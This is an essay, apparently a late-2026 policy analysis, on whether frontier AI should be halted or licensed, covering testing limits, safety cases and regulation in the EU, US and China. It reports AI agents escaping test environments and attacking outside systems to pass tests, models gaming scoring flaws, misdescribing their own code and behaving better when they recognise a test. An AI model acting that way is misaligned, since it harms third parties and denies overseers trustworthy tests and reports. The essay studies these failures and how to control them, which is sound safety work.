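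### Loss of control, or too much effort on a test?

Krueger sees incidents like these as early signs that people are losing control of AI. A less alarming interpretation is that the July models tried too hard to pass a badly designed test, and the network was not secure enough to contain them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" (the number of agent actions recovered from the attack) and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

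The evidence on the agents' aims mostly favours the less alarming interpretation. They were trying to get a passing score, for themselves or for each other, and nearly all the trouble came from tasks that nobody has ever solved. OpenAI also reports that giving its models the instructions and software it uses in its products can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this test. The result is preliminary and OpenAI's reputation is at stake, but it suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up.

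Poor security as an explanation offers limited reassurance, because a company can't repair a weakness that only its agents have discovered. OpenAI had isolated the agents, but they got out partly by finding software flaws that nobody had known about. It fixed the flaws it found in early July, and the agents found others within days. Better security would still have made the attack harder. The explanation that the agents tried too hard is also compatible with Krueger's conclusion, because his argument doesn't require an AI that wants power. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test could do much worse to achieve a more important goal, and people will keep setting impossible tasks by mistake.

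Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by observing how agents behave when they have nothing left to gain. They could repeat the test in a properly sealed copy of the July environment, make every task solvable, tell each agent that it had already passed, leave credentials within its reach and let it keep running. If the pressure to pass explains the break-in, the agents should stop looking for ways out. If they kept collecting access, hid it from people as well as from the scoring program, or interfered when an operator told them to stop, the task could no longer explain their behaviour, and Krueger's interpretation would be much more likely. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a capable model might recognise the test. It would therefore be worth looking for the same signs in the records of agents doing ordinary work, especially after a job has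 finished.

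## Whether testing can show that an agent is safe

Krueger told the Canadian committee that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment is likely to change this in the foreseeable future. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he calls testing "largely a matter of vibes" and writes that no set of tests could show that an AI won't go rogue. If he is right, an agency that licensed powerful agents would have to either refuse them all or approve some on weak evidence.

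Taken literally, his claim is true of every product. No number of safe landings proves that an airliner will never crash. Regulators let airliners fly because they have good reason to expect very few crashes. An agency that licenses AI agents would therefore need to know how low a failure rate tests can establish, and whether that rate is low enough.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers give the invoice agent *n* tasks and it makes no harmful mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

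After 3,000 clean trials, the agent might therefore fail as often as once in every 1,000 tasks. If it does a million tasks a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million clean trials. That is practical for invoices, which a computer can generate and score with little compute. A single failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 a day.

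So the arithmetic alone doesn't prevent anyone from licensing an agent whose mistakes are small. But it relies on assumptions that agents often break.

#### Trials are not independent

Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and then vary the details. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials. The limit is then 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Failures in real use are also correlated. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so a forged invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and a forger who discovers this will send it to every customer who uses the model.

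It can be unclear what counts as a trial. After some Claude models got into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access. All four incidents also involved the same outside partner's tests, so they are hardly independent.

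#### Real use differs from the test

The limit of 3 ÷ *n* applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which Krueger co-wrote, lists several ways real use can differ. An agent may resist a few testers who spend a week trying to trick it, then give in when thousands of users try for a year. Or its preferences may shift slowly during long jobs, which a short test would miss.

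People also change agents after testing. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI* (2023), Krueger warned that it may be impossible to predict how a model will behave once it is trained on new data or combined with other tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt.

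A company can reduce this problem by releasing an agent in stages, first to a hundred customers and then to a thousand, and watching for errors. This works if failures are scattered and become more common gradually, but it gives no warning when all the copies fail at once, as they could if the model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do harm.

#### Models can recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the researchers asked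 the models directly, the scores show how well models can recognize tests, but not how often they notice them unprompted or whether noticing changes what they do.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they say they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which they behaved much as they otherwise would. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites others that link such statements to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

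Newer models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

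Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, which a regulator would most need to know. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

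Running more trials doesn't solve this. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean trials then give information about real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit.

#### One failure may be too many

Nobody can undo a pandemic the way a company can refund a wrong payment of $200. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring a developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1 percent over the whole period of use. An agent that does a million tasks a day for a year would then need a chance of catastrophe below about one in 365 billion per task. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a catastrophe, as many tasks as the agent would do in 3,000 years.

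Engineers deal with rare failures by adding backups, such as separate brakes for each wheel of a car. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a bad payment once in 1,000 tasks, and two programs check every payment, each missing one bad payment in 100. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, one bad payment gets through every ten days. Testers can measure the agent's error rate and each checker's in thousands of trials instead of millions. But if the second checker misses exactly the payments that the first one misses, ten bad payments get through every day. Two checkers built from similar models might well share a weakness. Developers can train them on different data and measure how often their mistakes coincide, but it is much harder to rule out that a clever agent will find a trick that fools both.

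### What alignment training and interpretability could add

An agency could rely less on tests if it had some other reason to trust the model. Developers try to supply one through alignment training, which adjusts the model by rewarding the behaviour they want. This may make failures rarer, but developers can't learn from the training how rare they have become. Krueger calls this "the assurance problem" in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, and thinks it may be much harder than alignment. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it really means that the model seems aligned to the company.

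Some specialists have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. His estimate assumed no further progress on alignment. Another researcher quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Such judgements deserve some weight, but an agency can't check them the way it could check an experiment.

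Better test results can also mislead. On peralice's set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for the next best model, and at first it seemed almost unbelievably honest. But some apparent false alarms turned out to be real cheating, because the model had misdescribed its own code. It also exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. If developers train a model until it does well on recognisable traps, its scores will improve whether or not it has become more honest elsewhere.

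Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might help because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". They can strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its activations.

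This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of test recognition. But Hua and colleagues had created the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for and could tell when they had succeeded. An auditor examining an ordinary model has no known answer to check against. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, adds in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods make errors and struggle to prove that a model is not deceiving anyone, but he still wants developers to use them alongside other checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in a December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is happening with frontier models.

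Krueger gives two main reasons for not expecting a solution soon. He told Mattila that researchers have worked on alignment, testing and interpretability for over a decade without finding a plan that would solve them in any known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. The problems might take decades, or be effectively unsolvable for today's kind of system. The lack of progress is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of that decade few people worked on the problems and they had no capable agents to study. His second reason is that companies plan to have AI design its successors, which might work so differently that today's methods no longer apply. This is more convincing, since faster AI research would speed up the safety work but also make its results outdated sooner.

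An opinion article in Scientific American argues that testing can't show that an agent is safe, even in principle, because infinitely many good and bad goals are consistent with the same test results. But infinitely many theories are also consistent with every measurement of a bridge, and engineers can ignore most of them because they can use physics to judge which are plausible. AI developers have no comparable theory of which goals their training is likely to produce. Such a theory would be more useful for licensing than a large number of additional tests.

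### Putting the burden on the developer

Krueger's critics don't have to believe that tests prove safety. The commenter who wanted mandatory, independently reviewed safety cases agreed that no test proves much, especially when models recognise tests and can hide their abilities. The same commenter asked what would happen if AI companies spent half their resources on building strong safety cases.

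Other industries turned to safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Companies had followed detailed rules without thinking hard enough about what could go wrong in their own systems. Critics say that safety cases are so hard to write and review well that a bad one may create false confidence.

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen describe how an AI developer could build one. The developer describes the whole system and the setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, argues that each part is unlikely to cause those outcomes alone, and does the same for the parts in combination. The paper describes four kinds of argument, with the AI as a robber who might steal a diamond:

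- Inability: the system could not do the harm even without restrictions. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: safeguards prevent the system from doing it. (The robber is in jail.)
- Trustworthiness: the system could do the harm but won't. (The robber doesn't steal.)
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system safe. (The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond.)

#### A case for one claim

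Suppose the seller of the invoice agent claims that it will not pay any account the customer hasn't approved. A control argument for this could have four parts, each with its own evidence:

1. The agent can move money only through the bank's payment service, which refuses accounts that are not on the customer's list. Reviewers read the code and submit thousands of payments to false accounts.
2. The agent can't change the list. Reviewers try to change it using every tool and password the agent has.
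3. A forger can't easily get a false account onto the list. The bank phones the supplier at a number it already holds, and testers send forged requests to see whether staff make the call.
4. The agent can't break into the bank or the bookkeeper's account. Outside experts instruct a model that is good at hacking to try, using the agent's connections.

This case doesn't depend on the model's goals, because the bank would refuse the payment even if the model acted against the customer. The fourth part is the weakest, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI used previously unknown software flaws. Reviewers would want the bank to limit the total loss in case that part failed.

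The claim that a frontier model won't misuse its abilities is much harder to support. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting, so a developer could argue that a system was safe from its inability alone. They expected that argument to fail as models improved, and it is now very doubtful for hacking. When it fails, a developer must rely on control or trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues thought a strong case for the trustworthiness of advanced systems would probably need fundamental research advances, which is close to Krueger's present view.

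#### A real case and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a safety case about its models' goals. It makes eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models says that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because of recent incidents during hacking tests. A good safety case should change with new evidence, but Anthropic had underestimated a danger it had already found. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that earlier system cards had already reported the two flaws it blamed for its own incidents, motivated reasoning and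 a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Three METR researchers checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the report itself. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. A licensing agency would need reviewers who have more access and whose findings the developer can't block.

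Clymer and colleagues also want a separate team of experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The idea came from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case had failed to prevent the disaster. A second team helps because reviewers who see only the developer's case may not notice a danger it leaves out.

### Where the comparison with aircraft and drugs fails

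Drug trials often involve only a few thousand patients, so the 3 ÷ *n* limit applies to them too, and some rare side effects appear only after regulators approve the drug. This is usually tolerable because one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's, and regulators can withdraw the drug. Aviation regulators accept far less risk when a failure could kill many people, but they also know how metal wears out and can check the backups for each important part, so they don't rely on test flights alone. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* similarly notes that car crash tests closely resemble real crashes and that carmakers can recall a faulty model.

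Unlike a drug or an aircraft wing, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested and look for ways around its safety limits. AI companies also replace their models every few months, while drugs stay the same for decades. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The comparison with drugs and aircraft works fairly well for the invoice agent, whose failures are limited and whose licence an agency can suspend, but not for a model that might spread or cause a disaster before anyone could withdraw it.

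### What evidence would justify a licence

Companies could already produce enough evidence for the invoice agent. An agency should want millions of varied test invoices with very few serious errors, a failed attempt by outside experts to steal money through the agent, and a gradual release. If the bank enforces a limit on losses, the remaining risk is a sum of money that an insurer could cover.

The developer of a frontier model that can hack and write its own tools would need to provide stronger evidence. It should show that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. To do this, it could suppress the model's ability to recognise tests and compare test results with records of real work. The agency would also need to know that auditors can find hidden goals. One team could train a set of models, some with a concealed harmful tendency, and ask independent auditors to identify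 those. Even if the auditors found all 60 planted flaws in such an exercise, they might still miss up to 5 percent of similar flaws, and perhaps more of those that arise by accident. The developer would therefore need safeguards that work when the auditors are wrong, and a reliable way to shut down every copy of the model.

Anthropic's case falls well short of this, since the company claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if its models have pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. An agency that insisted on the stronger evidence would have to refuse the most capable models for now. The immediate result would be much like the halt Krueger wants, but developers would know what they had to show to end it.

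## How far AI development is already regulated

Neither the United States nor the European Union has an agency that licenses frontier models, so a developer there can train one without first proving that it will be safe. Krueger ended his Guardian article by calling for an end to "the unregulated development of increasingly powerful, autonomous, unconstrained AI", but development was not literally unregulated in March 2026, because developers already had legal duties in Europe, California and China. Most of those duties concern the release of a model, however, and the agents that broke out that summer did so during companies' own tests.

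### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Each must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 exceeds that threshold, but DeepSeek-R1 doesn't. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model for other reasons.

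A company must tell the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of these models, according to the Commission's help page for the Act. Under *Article 55*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from hackers, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission counts loss of control among the risks and includes models used in agents, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of the companies concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply.

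These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and examine models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Inspectors can ask for a model's weights and for every kind of access that employees have, and they can make the company turn off software that would record what the inspectors look at.

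If inspectors find a serious risk, the Commission can "request" that the company reduce it, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it, under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the Act. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the same edition. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

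The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, even before opening formal proceedings, if the model appears to break the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. This comes close to the blocking power that Amodei wants the US government to have. But the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time and identify an apparent breach. Its order would also apply only in the EU, so the company could go on training the model in California and using it there to build the next one.

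The Commission also prefers persuading companies to ordering them, and describes technical discussions with them as its "first tool of choice". Agence Europe reported, before the new powers began, that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

#### The delayed rules

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The makers of these systems must keep logs and make sure a person can oversee and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

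The delay matters for agents because the delayed parts of the Act deal most directly with human control over a system in use. Even when they start, they probably won't cover an agent that tidies an inbox or pays invoices, since neither task is on the high-risk list. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in June that the Act already covers agents and needs no update, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Act does cover the models inside agents, but the company that writes the invoice agent's scaffold and chooses its tools has few duties if it uses somebody else's model. Since August, those duties may include making sure that people dealing directly with the agent know it is an AI. This disclosure is a small part of what Chan and colleagues wanted from identifiers.

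### Did the Act cover the break-ins?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during other tests. The amended EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has two exemptions that might apply to such tests. One covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and the other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research before release.

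These exemptions fit most of what happened at OpenAI, because nearly all of its agents ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI was testing it after its release and had a duty to manage its systemic risks. The Commission could also argue that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and that this would mean very little if everything a company did during development were exempt.

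Testing "in real world conditions" is also not exempt. The agents did reach the real world, but the phrase most naturally refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents contained. The Commission's argument about Sol is stronger.

Even if the Act applied, OpenAI could object to a fine because Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone. The duty to report also covers only a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agents took private code and data, and it is debatable whether that is serious enough.

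The official explanation of the exemption, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. This is a good reason to exempt a university laboratory from the paperwork, but a much weaker one to exempt a company whose unreleased model can break into other people's servers.

#### The Commission's response

The European Commission reports that on 9 October it held a special meeting of its 60-member scientific panel about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that day. The AI Office had already asked the most advanced developers for information, including whether their models run in environments the models can't escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under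 human direction’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents, but the office found them insufficient.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The same sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would avoid the exemption only if the duty to assess risk covers such research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

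An investigation could be useful even without a fine. If a company offers to address a systemic risk, such as by sealing its test environments properly, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. A company that didn't want a court to rule on the research exemption would have a reason to make such an offer.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With every new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

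SB 53 also covers companies' internal use of their own models. Companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, and their frameworks must address the risk that a model will evade human oversight. But the state has no inspectors for this and cannot block a model. It relies on companies' reports and on employees, whom the law protects if they reveal a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

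A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the July incident, the most serious known failure of AI agents, and METR found little sign that the agents planned to deceive OpenAI's staff. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report it.

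Ordinary law still applies to a break-in, but the main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. A civil claim for carelessness would be easier to make. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit among the cases the site follows.

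Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature originally passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and mostly follows California's law. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million.

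### Washington

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. The order put pressure on California but did not relieve any company of its duties there, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

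Trump's tone changed in the autumn of 2026, after the break-ins. On 14 September he was still calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. So far he has mainly changed what he says, and none of these remarks gave developers a new legal duty.

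The US government made Anthropic switch off two models in June, without any law designed for frontier AI. No European or Californian official has done anything similar. American companies therefore face a government that can make them switch off a model but has not told them in advance what would lead it to do so.

### China

China comes closest to licensing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice means getting their approval before launch. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and other laws allow fines.

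The assessment mostly covers what a model says. The national standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that incites people to overthrow the state, and calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. That allows a failure rate of one in twenty, which may be tolerable for forbidden political remarks but would be far too high for an agent that might cause a disaster. A government framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

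The measures also exempt AI that a company researches or develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore test a dangerous agent internally without the approval it would need to launch a chatbot, although the government has considerable informal power over Chinese companies.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who can inspect a model | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a release? | Can they stop training? |
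|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office and experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, within the EU, for an apparent breach | Not expressly |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No routine inspectors | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | No routine inspectors | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
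| US federal policy | No general law | Government testers, if the company agrees | None specific to frontier AI | Only with powers meant for other purposes | No specific power |
| China's interim measures | In force since August 2023 | Chinese regulators | Set by other laws | Yes, by refusing registration | No |

### What companies have promised

The main written limits on training a more capable model come from the companies themselves. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them, and no government can punish a company for breaking the promise.

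Under the resulting safety frameworks, each company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches a given level of ability, the company must add safeguards before going further. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

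Anthropic's framework used to contain the firmest commitment. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would determine the pace of development. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular risk reports. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but the companies were already competing in 2023, so the promise was only useful if it held under that pressure. The Next Web reported that a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision as one reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

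SB 53 did not prevent the change. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. But a company can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law is therefore good at catching companies that break their published promises, but it does not stop them from openly promising less.

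#### Outside evaluators

Companies have become more open to inspection since the summer. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

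This is an improvement on July, when three outsiders had six days to study the OpenAI break-in, because people who work inside a company for months can ask about an alarm on the day it goes off. Anthropic compares these evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government, and a bank cannot send them away. The evaluators are there because the companies agreed to have them, and they can report a dangerous training run but not stop it. The AI Office can demand equally deep access by law, but only for models that the Act covers.

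#### What agent developers publish

Smaller companies disclose much less. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. Developers had published results from internal safety tests for only 5 of the 30, and information about testing by outsiders was public for only 7. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, developers had published safety tests of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

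The index covers only what companies published up to the end of 2025. It misses any improvement since then, and some developers may test carefully without publishing the results. But if developers publish nothing, customers choosing an agent can't tell which of them are careful. Krueger's complaint in The Guardian that most agents lack basic safety documentation was accurate.

### How much of Krueger's description holds

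Krueger's word "unregulated" is wrong about selling a frontier model in Europe or China, where officials can keep one off the market, but it is nearly right about deciding to train one. A developer may have to notify the European Commission or publish a framework, but no law in the table requires permission to start training, however capable the model is likely to be. "Unconstrained" is less fair, since SB 53 holds the largest companies to the limits they publish, though they may loosen those limits later.

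Krueger also overstated the problem when he complained that developers had no duty to report incidents. They had one in Europe and California by March 2026, but lawmakers defined incidents so narrowly that the July break-in may not have qualified. Legislators could fix this without halting development by requiring companies to report any agent that escapes a test and by ending the research exemption for models that can attack outsiders. These changes would have given OpenAI a strong reason to act on its June alarm. They would not satisfy Krueger, because a company that reported every escape and secured every test could still train a more capable model.

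## Whether a halt could be agreed, verified and enforced

No country can impose a worldwide halt by itself, so governments that distrust each other would have to agree on one. Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that they would find it easier to give up advanced AI hardware than to follow shared rules for using it safely. He compares only how well different treaties would work once signed and leaves aside whether governments would sign them.

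### Why stopping might be easier

Krueger imagines a treaty between the United States and China that allows some AI work and forbids the rest. Each government would have to know where the other's chips were. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to trust that the United States had really lost it, and Krueger fears that a dispute over the missing chips could quickly lead to war. If nobody made or shipped advanced chips, there would be fewer such disputes.

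Inspectors would also have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. The simplest rule would approve a fixed list of existing models and ban further training. Krueger doubts this goes far enough, because people could make an approved model more powerful without training it, by using it to design better tools for itself. Inspectors could forbid requests that help AI research, but a user could split a forbidden project into a hundred ordinary programming questions.

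If the treaty allowed new models that passed safety tests, the two governments would have to agree on the tests. Each would prefer tests that favoured its own models, and each could train its models to pass the other's tests without being safe. They might also disagree about what "safe" means, since China's existing assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that licenses new models, but a weaker one against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their treaty limits the number of operations in a training run, so the two sides don't have to agree on whether a model is safe. Inspectors would still have to check what each data centre was doing.

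Leaving out the politics is harder to justify, since a government makes a political choice when it breaks a treaty just as it does when it refuses to sign one. Krueger answers that we may assume a government adopts any policy, but not that people then obey it. That is a fair way to compare how well policies would work, but not to decide which one to campaign for. Suppose a treaty to remove all the chips had a 1 percent chance of being signed and a 90 percent chance of holding if signed, while a looser treaty had a 10 percent chance of being signed and a 50 percent chance of holding. The looser treaty would be over five times as likely to succeed.

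### Treaties, national laws and secret projects

David Manheim, who mostly agrees with Krueger, objects to presenting a halt and regulation as alternatives. He argues that treaties, national regulation and research solve different problems. A country can deal with fraud or discrimination by AI through its own laws, but no country can end an international race alone. The three also support each other. Research produces ways to measure what a model can do, regulation requires companies to use them, and a treaty gives governments a reason to hold back together. Most treaties rely on national authorities for much of the checking.

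Krueger replied that he did not mean to present a halt and regulation as opposed, but that a halt is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly. Manheim's point still matters for which comes first, because an American agency that already inspected data centres could start checking compliance with a treaty at once, without having to train inspectors first.

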